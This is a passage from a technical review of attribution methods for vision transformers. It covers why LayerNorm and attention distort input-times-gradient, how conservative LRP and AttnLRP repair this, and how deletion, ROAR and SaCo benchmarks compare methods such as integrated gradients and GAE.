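Barkan and colleagues considered Chefer relevance and GAE the strongest existing methods for vision transformers, citing results in which they outperformed LRP, partial LRP, Grad-CAM and rollout. Those comparisons did not include integrated gradients, so the reputation of the two newer methods didn't depend on outperforming it.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, testing integrated gradients alongside raw attention, rollout, Chefer relevance, GAE and five other methods on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B, a version of ViT-B trained more data-efficiently. They also reported that the usual deletion measures are poor at distinguishing some of the leading methods from random maps.

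## Why transformer layers distort input-times-gradient, 2022 to 2024

In a ReLU network without biases, input-times-gradient attributions add up to the class score. In a vision transformer they don't, even ignoring biases, because attention multiplies numbers that all depend on the image, and LayerNorm divides by a number that also depends on it. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) calculated how much attribution these operations add or remove, and proposed a repair that takes a few lines of code. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) proposed different rules for some of the same operations. They also published deletion scores for integrated gradients, input-times-gradient and the repaired methods on the same ViT-B/16.

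### Products and quotients

The product $f = ab$ equals 6 at (2, 3). The slope with respect to $a$ is 3 and the slope with respect to $b$ is 2, so input-times-gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 to $a$ and 3 × 2 = 6 to $b$. Each 6 correctly measures how much the output would fall if that input alone were set to zero. But the two values add up to 12, twice the output, so they can't both be shares of it.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline avoids the double counting. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, the inputs are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$ and the slopes are $3\alpha$ and $2\alpha$. The average slopes are 1.5 and 1, so $a$ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3 and $b$ gets 3 × 1 = 3.

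The quotient $a/b$ has an output of 2 at (6, 3). Its slopes with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $1/3$ and $-6/9$, so input-times-gradient assigns 2 to $a$ and −2 to $b$. These add up to zero instead of the output. Integrated gradients can't start its path from (0, 0), because the quotient is undefined there. Starting from (0, 3), it assigns 2 to $a$ and 0 to $b$, because $b$ doesn't change along the path.

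One calculation covers both cases. Multiply all inputs by a factor $t$ and take the slope of the output at $t = 1$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(tx)\Big|_{t=1} = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The total of input-times-gradient measures how fast the output grows when the whole input is scaled up. It equals the output only if the output grows in proportion to the input.

| Function | Output after scaling by $t$ | Total of input-times-gradient |
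|---|---|---|
| ReLU network without biases | $t\,f(x)$ | the output |
| Product $ab$ | $t^2\,ab$ | twice the output |
| Quotient $a/b$ | $a/b$ | zero |

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove the same results for products and quotients when biases receive attributions too.

A wrong total does not affect the ranking of pixels if every attribution is off by the same factor. For a product of two inputs, input-times-gradient is exactly double integrated gradients from zero, so both methods rank the inputs identically. The rankings can differ when a network mixes operations. Let $f = ab + c$ at (2, 3, 5), with an output of 11. Input-times-gradient gives 6, 6 and 5, while integrated gradients from zero gives 3, 3 and 5.

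The two methods therefore give different deletion orders. Input-times-gradient ranks $a$ first, and deleting it lowers the output to 5. Deleting $b$ then changes nothing, because the product is already zero, and deleting $c$ lowers the output to 0. Integrated gradients ranks $c$ first. Deleting it lowers the output to 6, and the next deletion lowers it to 0. Integrated gradients would score better on this test because the area under its most-first curve is smaller.

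### What LayerNorm passes back

Let $\mu$ be the mean of a token's entries, $v$ their variance and $e$ the small constant in LayerNorm's denominator. Before its learned scale and offset, LayerNorm computes

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{v + e}}.$$

Scaling the token by $t$ multiplies $x_i - \mu$ by $t$ and $v$ by $t^2$:

$$y_i(t) = \frac{t\,(x_i - \mu)}{\sqrt{t^2 v + e}}, \qquad \frac{dy_i}{dt}\Big|_{t=1} = y_i - \frac{v}{v+e}\,y_i = \frac{e}{e+v}\,y_i.$$

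The term $y_i$ comes from the numerator and the negative term from the denominator. Multiplying both sides by the gradient of the class score with respect to $y_i$ and summing over $i$ gives the total attribution before and after the layer:

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{e}{e+v}\,\sum_i y_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial y_i}.$$

Ali and colleagues reach the same equation by differentiating the layer directly. With a variance of 1 and the common setting $e = 10^{-6}$, the layer passes back about a millionth of the total. The learned scale that follows doesn't change this, but the learned offset acts as a bias and accounts for part of the total.

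A token with entries 1, 2 and 6 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.16, so LayerNorm turns the last entry into 1.39. If that number is the class score, input-times-gradient assigns the entries attributions of 0.04, −0.11 and 0.07, which add up to zero. These values barely indicate that the large entry produced the output. If the standard deviation is treated as a constant when computing the gradient, the attributions are −0.15, −0.31 and 1.85, which add up to the class score of 1.39.

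In ViT-B/16, the class token passes through a final LayerNorm with no residual connection around it. The attributions on the class token just before that layer must therefore add up to almost zero, however large the logit is. In the layers below, residual connections carry attributions around the other LayerNorms, so the total over the pixels need not be zero, but it has no fixed relation to the logit.

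Doubling a token leaves the output of LayerNorm almost unchanged, so the near-zero total follows from a correct gradient. It is a mistake to interpret the products as shares of the score.

Integrated gradients still satisfies completeness on a transformer, as it does for any smooth function, but LayerNorm may bring back saturation along the path. When the path starts from zero, each patch token begins as its position embedding plus a bias, and the patch's content is added gradually. LayerNorm responds almost only to the token's direction. If the content is perpendicular to the starting token and ends up four times as long, the token turns by 45 degrees in the first quarter of the path and by only 31 degrees in the rest. Most of the steps would then fall where the model's output hardly changes. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Achtibat and colleagues measure how much this happens in trained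 models.

### What attention and GELU pass back

Suppose the class token attends to a patch of grass and a patch of stripes. The comparisons between its query and their keys are 1.10 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. To keep the example small, let each value be a single number, 0 for the grass and 4 for the stripes, and let the output be the class score:

$$0.75 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 4 = 1.$$

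The grass contributes nothing through its value, but it lowers the score by drawing attention away from the stripes. With equal weights, the score would be 2.

If the weights and values were separate inputs, input-times-gradient would give 1 to the value of the stripes and 1 to their weight, for a total of twice the output, as in the product case. But the weights come out of a softmax, and the backward pass continues through it to the comparisons. The slope of the score with respect to the grass comparison is 0.75 × (0 − 1) = −0.75, and multiplying by 1.10 gives −0.82. The comparison is a product of a query and a key, so each of them gets the full −0.82. The attributions add up to 1 − 0.82 − 0.82, or about −0.65, even though the score is positive.

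The scaling argument gives the general formula. Multiplying queries, keys and values by $t$ multiplies the comparisons $s$ by $t^2$ and the values $u$ by $t$, so for an output $y$ the total is

$$y + 2\,\text{Cov}_p(s, u),$$

where the covariance uses the attention weights $p$ as probabilities. The total is too high when the tokens that attract the most attention also have the largest values, and too low when they have the smallest. Ali and colleagues derive the same extra term, and they note that it will rarely be zero because the comparisons and the values come from the same tokens. Some attention heads therefore get too much weight in the map and others too little.

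GELU, the activation function in the MLPs, causes a milder version of the problem. It multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on that input. At an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84, but input-times-gradient gives 1.08, about 29 percent more. For large positive inputs, the gate stays close to 1 and the excess disappears.

### Conservative LRP

The repair proposed by Ali and colleagues is to treat the troublesome factors as constants during the backward pass. The model computes its scores as usual, but the software blocks the gradient at the attention weights and at the denominator of every LayerNorm:

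$$y_j = \sum_i x_i\,[\,p_{ij}\,]_{\text{const}}, \qquad y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\big[\sqrt{v+e}\,\big]_{\text{const}}}.$$

Both operations are then linear for the purpose of computing the gradient, and input-times-gradient conserves the total in a linear layer without a bias. This is equivalent to applying LRP's basic rule, which divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution, to attention and LayerNorm. The implementation adds a "detach" command in two places and then runs ordinary input-times-gradient. On one text dataset, this took 0.012 seconds per input, compared with 0.017 for the unmodified method, because there is less gradient to compute.

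After the repair, biases still absorb some relevance, and GELU still passes back more than its output. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the MLP's activation function.

Ali and colleagues tested transformers on text and graphs, but did not test a standard vision transformer. Seven of their nine datasets are text: two sets of movie reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), three classification tasks on tweets and two on dialogue. For these they trained transformers that started from the embeddings of BERT, a pretrained language model. The other two datasets were BACE, a set of 1,522 molecules, and MNIST superpixels, in which each handwritten digit becomes a graph of small image regions. For both, they used a two-layer Graphormer,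 a transformer for graphs.

Their main test runs deletion in reverse. It starts from an empty input, adds words or regions from the most relevant downward, and records the probability of the correct class. A larger area under that curve is better. Here are four of the nine datasets:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | BACE | MNIST superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
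| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.653 | 0.358 |
| GAE | 0.821 | 0.872 | 0.675 | 0.426 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Repaired attention only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| Repaired LayerNorm only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both repairs | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from repairing LayerNorm. Repairing attention alone helps a little on SST-2 and slightly hurts on IMDB. This fits the arithmetic, since LayerNorm removes nearly all of the total attribution, while attention can increase or decrease it.

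On the digits, input-times-gradient ranked regions well even though it failed conservation. Ali and colleagues plotted the sum of its attributions against the model's output and found that the two were almost anticorrelated. The attributions were useless as shares of the score, yet they ranked the regions nearly as well as the repaired attributions did (0.942 against 0.948). The test measures only the order of the regions, which the distortions may have had little chance to change in a two-layer network.

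Unmodified input-times-gradient also outperformed GAE on six of the nine datasets. GAE was the strongest transformer-specific method in the comparison, so this result is evidence against dismissing input-times-gradient for transformers in general. Ali and colleagues did not test integrated gradients, although they cite it as a method designed to satisfy conservation.

### The rules of AttnLRP

When the attention weights are held constant, the grass patch gets no relevance because its value is 0, even though it halves the score compared with equal attention. Conservative LRP can show which content a head passed on, but not why the head attended to it. Achtibat and colleagues object to this limitation and send relevance through the softmax as well.

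The method replaces each operation's function with a linear approximation and divides the relevance among the approximation's terms. Some approximations include a constant term, which may keep part of the relevance, as a bias does.

- **Softmax.** If weight $p_i$ receives relevance $R_i$, its comparison $s_i$ gets $s_i\,\big(R_i - p_i \sum_j R_j\big)$. This is exactly what input-times-gradient does at a softmax, and it doesn't conserve the total. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss by pointing out that a softmax of $N$ zeros still returns $1/N$ for each entry, so some of its output doesn't come from its inputs.
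- **Matrix products.** The rule first divides relevance among the terms of the sum, in proportion to their size, then gives half of each term's share to each factor. Weight $A_{ji}$, multiplied by values $V_{ip}$ to produce outputs $O_{jp}$, gets $\sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}\,R_{jp}/(2\,O_{jp})$, apart from a tiny stabilising number. The halves match what integrated gradients from zero gives for a product.
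- **LayerNorm.** Relevance passes through the division unchanged, which has the same effect as the constant denominator of Ali and colleagues. The paper's contribution here is a derivation from a linear approximation at zero. (It puts the relevance that LayerNorm would otherwise absorb at 99 percent, but its own formula and settings give 99.9999.)
- **GELU.** Relevance passes through unchanged, because the function has a single input and a single output.

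Applied to the grass and the stripes, with queries, keys and values as the inputs, the methods give:

| | Input-times-gradient | Integrated gradients from zero | Conservative LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the stripes | 1 | 1.648 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Query of the class token | −0.824 | −0.324 | 0 | −0.206 |
| Key of the grass | −0.824 | −0.324 | 0 | −0.206 |
| Total (the score is 1) | −0.648 | 1 | 1 | 0.088 |

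AttnLRP correctly gives the grass a negative attribution, but the softmax's constant term absorbs 0.912 of the relevance. Integrated gradients also gives the grass a negative attribution, and its attributions sum to the correct total. It works as it should in this small example, so its difficulties on real transformers must have other causes, such as noise or saturation across many layers.

Earlier LRP variants conserved the total at the softmax by passing relevance straight through, which can produce extremely large relevances. In the example, the comparison for the stripes is 0, but their weight is 0.25 and receives relevance. If a rule passes that relevance to the comparison, the next rule down divides it by the comparison's value of 0 plus the stabilising number. Achtibat and colleagues tried this on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and got relevances of up to $10^{15}$,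 while those from AttnLRP and conservative LRP stayed between −4 and 4. They saw similar instabilities in preliminary tests of the LRP rules behind Chefer relevance and left that method out of their tables.

For vision transformers, they add one more rule because the maps were noisy. They attribute the noise to shattered gradients, and report that language models did not visibly suffer from it. The γ-rule dampens contributions that work against a unit's output. If inputs contribute $z_i$ to a positive output $z$, input $i$ gets the share

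$$\frac{z_i + \gamma z_i^{+}}{z + \gamma \sum_k z_k^{+}},$$

where $z_i^{+}$ is $z_i$ if positive and zero otherwise. For contributions of 3 and −2 to an output of 1, the basic rule gives shares of 3 and −2. With $\gamma = 0.25$ they shrink to 2.14 and −1.14, and with a very large $\gamma$ they become 1 and 0. The shares always add up to 1, but small differences between large opposing numbers no longer dominate the map. Achtibat and colleagues use 0.25 for the layer that turns patches into tokens and 0.05 for the linear layers outside attention.

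Nishankar and colleagues list AttnLRP, like rollout, as undefined on the six vision transformers that lack a class token attending to every patch. This seems too strict, because AttnLRP's rules apply to one operation at a time and don't require a class token. They should also work on other models built from softmax attention, LayerNorm and linear layers. Models with a different kind of attention would need new rules.

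### Deletion scores on ViT-B/16

Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on 3,200 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. They ran most-first and least-first deletion, replacing pixels with zero and recording the class logit after each of $N$ steps. The score is the average gap between the two curves:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\Big[S_c\big(x_k^{\text{least-first}}\big) - S_c\big(x_k^{\text{most-first}}\big)\Big].$$

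A score of 6 means that the logit was on average 6 points higher when the pixels ranked least relevant were removed first. All methods except AtMan explained the logit rather than the probability. The table also gives results for two larger models, ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32, and the number of backward passes per photograph.

| Method | Backward passes | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
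| Random | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Input-times-gradient | 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| SmoothGrad | 20 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 2.21 |
| Rollout | 0 | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| GAE | 1 | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| AtMan | 0 | 0.70 | 1.58 | 0.09 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| Conservative LRP, basic rule | 1 | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
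| Conservative LRP, γ-rule | 1 | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

Standard errors are at most 0.04 on ViT-B/16 and 0.08 on the larger models. AtMan and KernelSHAP do not compute gradients. AtMan suppresses the attention to one token at a time, so it needs a forward pass for every token. KernelSHAP fits a simple model to the scores of masked photographs, and it used 2,000 samples per photograph.

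The GAE entry for ViT-B/16 may be wrong. Achtibat and colleagues list it as 2.60, but the areas they report under its two curves, 6.22 and 4.01, differ by 2.21. With the lower figure, GAE would fall behind conservative LRP with the basic rule.

Integrated gradients scores almost twice as high as input-times-gradient on ViT-B/16 and somewhat higher on ViT-L/32, but lower on ViT-L/16, so twenty times the computation doesn't reliably give a better ranking. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients failed to solve the noise problem in large transformers. That conclusion is fair for these image models, where AttnLRP scores four to seven times as high, but too sweeping for text. On Llama 2, integrated gradients raised the deletion score from 0.12 to 1.23 for movie reviews and from 0.18 to 4.05 for Wikipedia articles.

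They ran integrated gradients with a software library's default of 20 steps, the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues found adequate in 2017. More steps or a different reference image might have improved its scores. Their description of the method doesn't specify which reference image they used.

SmoothGrad does no better than a random order on any of the three models. This may be less because of noise than because the version tested averages plain gradients and doesn't multiply them by the image. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by roughly minus the pixel's value times its gradient, and rescaled pixels can be negative, so deleting a pixel with a large positive gradient and a negative value raises the score. Because SmoothGrad measures sensitivity while the test measures how much each pixel contributes, the result is weak evidence about whether averaging over noisy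 copies helps on a transformer. A row for SmoothGrad multiplied by the input would have been more informative.

The relevance rows make it possible to separate the effect of conservation from that of noise. With the basic rule, conservative LRP treats linear layers exactly as input-times-gradient does, so the difference between the two must come from LayerNorm, attention and possibly GELU. Adding the γ-rule and then AttnLRP's rule for the softmax gives two further steps:

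| Change in deletion score | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From input-times-gradient to conservative LRP | +1.73 | +3.76 | +3.09 |
| Adding the γ-rule | +3.53 | +2.01 | +1.92 |
| From there to AttnLRP | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.07 |

Restoring conservation at least triples the score on every model. This is better evidence than the text and digit experiments that distortions in LayerNorm and attention damage a vision transformer's pixel ranking. But on ViT-B/16, the γ-rule adds twice as much to the score as restoring conservation does, which suggests that noise in the linear layers was the larger problem there. AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax adds very little, and Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax, as conservative LRP does, when speed matters.

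The best methods in the table need about as much computation as input-times-gradient. AttnLRP needs one backward pass with some extra arithmetic, plus a second forward pass if the software saves memory by recomputing intermediate results. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies such rules to forecasting models by multiplying the input by a modified gradient. The repaired methods can therefore be seen as versions of input-times-gradient that change how the gradient passes through certain layers.

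The size of AttnLRP's lead depends partly on tuning. Achtibat and colleagues tried several combinations of rules for the different kinds of layer, chose the one with the best deletion result, and reported its deletion results. They also tuned SmoothGrad, AtMan and the rollout methods on a subset of the data but left integrated gradients at its default settings.

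## What deletion scores can and cannot show, 2019 to 2026

Most of the evidence against integrated gradients and input-times-gradient on vision transformers comes from deletion tests, including those reported by Achtibat and colleagues. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that a model's score in such tests may fall only because the damaged photograph is unlike the images the model was trained on.

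### Retraining on damaged photographs

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy a network can lose because images with deleted pixels differ from its training images. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, classifies 76.68 percent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information about the label, and most of the original drop came from the altered images being unlike those the network was trained on.

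Their test, called remove and retrain (ROAR), takes this into account. It computes a map for every training and test photograph, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains five new networks from scratch on the result. A good map should remove the useful information, so lower accuracy is better. These are some of the ImageNet results, in percent:

| Order of removal | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
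|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Edge filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Plain gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Integrated gradients, squared and averaged over noisy copies | 70.76 | 58.34 | 29.41 |

Integrated gradients did worse than a random order at every level, and worse than an edge filter that doesn't use the network. The gap was wider on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, where accuracy with 90 percent of pixels removed was 60.30 percent for integrated gradients and 38.12 percent for the random order. Integrated gradients also did poorly in later runs on CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop until 70 percent of the pixels were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*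 (2019) took a similar result as a sign that axioms such as completeness can't replace benchmarks.

A companion experiment makes the result look less bad for integrated gradients. Hooker and colleagues also kept only the top-ranked pixels and retrained. With the top 10 percent from integrated gradients, the new networks reached 70.38 percent accuracy on ImageNet, against 63.60 percent for a random 10 percent. So the top 10 percent of pixels hold more information than a random 10 percent, and so do the bottom 10 percent, which are left after the top 90 percent are removed.

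The most likely reason is that pixels were ranked by signed attribution. This puts the strongest evidence against the class last, and a new network can learn from that evidence too. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, which ranks pixels by absolute value, integrated gradients did slightly better than random. The choice of reference image may also have worsened the result. They used a black reference image but replaced deleted pixels with the average colour, so the ranking measured the effect of a different change from the one made in the test.

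### The fill-in value and the removal order

Retraining creates a new problem because a network can learn from the pattern of removed pixels. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A perfect map marks the object, the test greys it out, and the new network learns to classify the picture by the position of the grey area. Accuracy stays high, so the perfect map gets a bad score.

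Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this happens with real maps. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the removal masks, which record where pixels are missing but contain no colours. With masks from a variant of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full photographs.

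Their remedy is to make the holes harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all missing pixels together, then adds a little noise. This changed how four versions of integrated gradients ranked in the retraining test:

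| Fill-in value | Most-first, best to worst | Least-first, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | plain, variance, squared, smoothed | smoothed, plain, squared, variance |
| Neighbouring pixels | smoothed, plain, squared, variance | smoothed, plain, squared, variance |

"Smoothed" applies SmoothGrad to integrated gradients, "squared" squares the noisy copies' maps before averaging them, and "variance" takes their variance. When the fill-in value was the average colour, the smoothed version was the worst of the four in one order and the best in the other, so a researcher who reported only one order could have drawn either conclusion.

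The new fill-in value raised the rank correlation between most-first and least-first deletion, across eight methods, from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it. A network that never trains on images with deleted pixels can't learn the shape of the deleted regions, so the improvement without retraining probably comes from images that look more normal. Rankings with and without retraining also came to agree, with correlations of 0.84 for most-first deletion and 0.94 for least-first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

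Agreement between two orders doesn't prove that either is right. Rong and colleagues point out that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant ones. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) also sought consistent rankings. Their paper, *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, treats the choice of fill-in as a problem separate from the deletion test. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) cites their paper when discussing how evaluation choices can be abused.

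### Ten methods on three vision transformers

Those experiments used convolutional networks. Wu and colleagues ran deletion tests without retraining on three vision transformers, ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B, using photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They compared integrated gradients with nine other methods, but did not test input-times-gradient. The nine were Grad-CAM, plain LRP, partial LRP, conservative LRP, Chefer relevance, raw attention, rollout, GAE and ATTCAT, which combines attention with gradients at the tokens.

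They scored each method on four existing measures, removing pixels in steps of 10 percent. Three measures remove the pixels ranked most important first. One of these tracks the model's accuracy, another the fall in the predicted class's probability, and the third that fall on a logarithmic scale. The fourth measure removes the pixels ranked least important first. On all three datasets, integrated gradients was the best of the ten methods on the first three measures and the worst on the fourth.

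They also tested random maps, which give every pixel a random number. On the existing measures, these looked comparable to published methods and sometimes beat partial LRP, Chefer relevance and ATTCAT. For one photograph of a linnet, removing the first 30 percent of pixels lowered the probability of "linnet" by more than 0.9 whether the order came from Chefer relevance, raw attention or a random map. The rest of the curve could therefore show little difference between them. A most-first score should always be reported with a random map's score, and a win for integrated gradients is weak evidence without one.

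Wu and colleagues proposed a different measure, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo). It sorts the pixels by attribution and splits them into $K$ groups of equal size. It then replaces one group at a time with the photograph's average value, leaving the other pixels intact, and records the fall in the predicted class's probability. For every pair of groups, the difference in attribution counts as positive if the group with more attribution causes at least as large a fall as the other, and as negative otherwise. The coefficient is the sum of these signed differences divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it runs from −1 to 1.

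Suppose three groups have attributions of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Pair | Difference in attribution | Falls in the expected order? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 3 | yes | +3 |
| First and third | 5 | yes | +5 |
| Second and third | 2 | no | −2 |

The coefficient is (3 + 5 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If another map ranks every pixel the same way but gives the groups values of 9, 8 and 1, the differences are 1, 8 and 7. The coefficient drops to (1 + 8 − 7)/16, or about 0.13, because the wrongly ordered pair now accounts for 7/16 of the total difference instead of 2/10. An ordinary deletion test would give both maps the same score.

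SaCo correctly gives random maps a score near zero. But it doesn't measure completeness, because adding the same number to every pixel's attribution leaves the differences between them unchanged. It also doesn't account for the size of the falls in confidence, so a pair of falls of 0.5 and 0.1 counts the same as a pair of 0.11 and 0.10.

These are the ImageNet results, averaged over the three models:

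| Method | $K = 5$ | $K = 10$ | $K = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Chefer relevance | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
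| Plain LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

With ten groups, integrated gradients scores far below GAE and Chefer relevance, slightly below raw attention, and well above plain and conservative LRP, which score about as low as a random map. Its position also depends on $K$. Raw attention scores twice as high as integrated gradients with five groups, but lower with twenty. Most of the other methods score lower as the groups get smaller, while integrated gradients scores slightly higher.

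Wu and colleagues conclude that methods using attention are generally more faithful, but in their own breakdown, gradients account for more of the improvement. Adding gradients to the last layer's attention weights raised the coefficient from 0.184 to 0.378, while combining the layers without gradients raised it only to 0.245. The poor result for integrated gradients may therefore have more to do with taking gradients at single pixels than with using gradients at all.

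With SaCo, conservative LRP loses to integrated gradients by 0.016 to 0.165. This is hard to reconcile with the deletion scores of Achtibat and colleagues, in which conservative LRP clearly beat integrated gradients on ViT-B/16, even with the basic rule. The two studies differ in the fill-in value, the model output they track, and whether they remove groups one at a time or cumulatively. Neither varies these choices separately, and until a study does, it will be unsettled which method ranks higher on a vision transformer.

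### Scattered pixels and whole patches

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so deleting 10 percent removes about 5,018. Scattering the deletions evenly removes about 26 pixels from each 256-pixel patch and changes all 196 tokens. Deleting the same area as whole patches changes about 20 tokens, and the other 176 enter the model unchanged.

Integrated gradients tends to produce speckled maps, and attention methods produce smooth ones, so deleting pixels damages the photograph differently for each. Without retraining, scattered holes may disrupt the model's predictions wherever they fall. A speckled map would then score well when the highest-ranked pixels are deleted first and badly when the lowest-ranked are deleted first, which is the pattern Wu and colleagues found for integrated gradients. This would also explain why random maps, which are as scattered as a map can be, did well. Wu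 and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Some evidence from convolutional networks suggests that deletion scores reflect more than the loss of information. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included random noise in a deletion test and concluded that isolating pixels also lowers the output. A related effect may be specific to gradients. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, reports that on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 integrated gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but the curve then stagnated. It links this to adversarial examples, which are small changes that fool a network, and notes that LRP did not run into them. The experiment used inpainting to avoid visible artefacts, so such artefacts can't fully explain the effect.

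Retraining reverses the advantage. A new network can adapt to scattered holes, and 5,018 evenly spread pixels are still enough for a coarse picture of about 71 by 71. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) come closest to testing this directly in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same area from bird photographs, then retrained a ResNet-50. Neither kind of removal uses any information about the model.

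| Area removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, one rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

By this test, the rectangle is a far better explanation, although both are random. The 57-point difference at 90 percent is much larger than the difference of less than 5 points between integrated gradients and a random order on ImageNet.

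Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps slightly. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the retraining score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons using Rong and colleagues' test, which fills removed areas from their neighbours, so making those areas less visible did not remove the bias. Across unblurred methods, the roughness of the removal masks accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in retrained accuracy. This is a correlation over a small number of methods, but the blurring experiment suggests that roughness affects accuracy.

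The test used a convolutional network with retraining, while most vision transformer papers skip retraining. It therefore doesn't establish the size, or even the direction, of the effect for vision transformers. A more useful experiment would take one ViT and one integrated gradients map, sum the map within each patch, and compare the ranking against GAE under both pixel deletion and patch deletion.

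The scatter of the pixels is unlikely to explain everything. AttnLRP also assigns relevance to single pixels, yet Achtibat and colleagues found that it scored four times as high as integrated gradients on ViT-B/16. Their score is the gap between the curves for the two removal orders, so a fast collapse alone doesn't raise it. Speckled maps can still score poorly, however well they rank the pixels, because the gap stays small if scattered holes drive both curves down early.

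### Deleting patches in both orders

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) deletes whole patches, which avoids leaving scattered holes in the image. It proposes BiCAM, which multiplies attention weights by gradients and values in the later layers and keeps the negative results as evidence against a class. To test BiCAM on ViT-B/16, Su and Luo set the 196 patches to zero one by one, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and measured the difference between the areas under the two curves. Their table also includes AG-CAM, an earlier method that combines attention with gradients.

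| Method | ImageNet, most-first (lower is better) | ImageNet, least-first (higher is better) | ImageNet, gap | VOC, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.205 | 0.474 | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| Chefer relevance | 0.174 | 0.514 | 0.340 | 0.403 |
| AG-CAM | 0.161 | 0.530 | 0.369 | 0.427 |
| BiCAM | 0.165 | 0.548 | 0.382 | 0.463 |

AG-CAM scores better on most-first deletion and BiCAM on least-first, so here too, which looks better depends on the deletion order. The last column comes from VOC photographs that contain objects of two classes. Rollout, whose map is the same for both classes, falls much further behind there than on ImageNet. Class-specific maps can evidently score better on a deletion test when the photographs contain objects of two classes.

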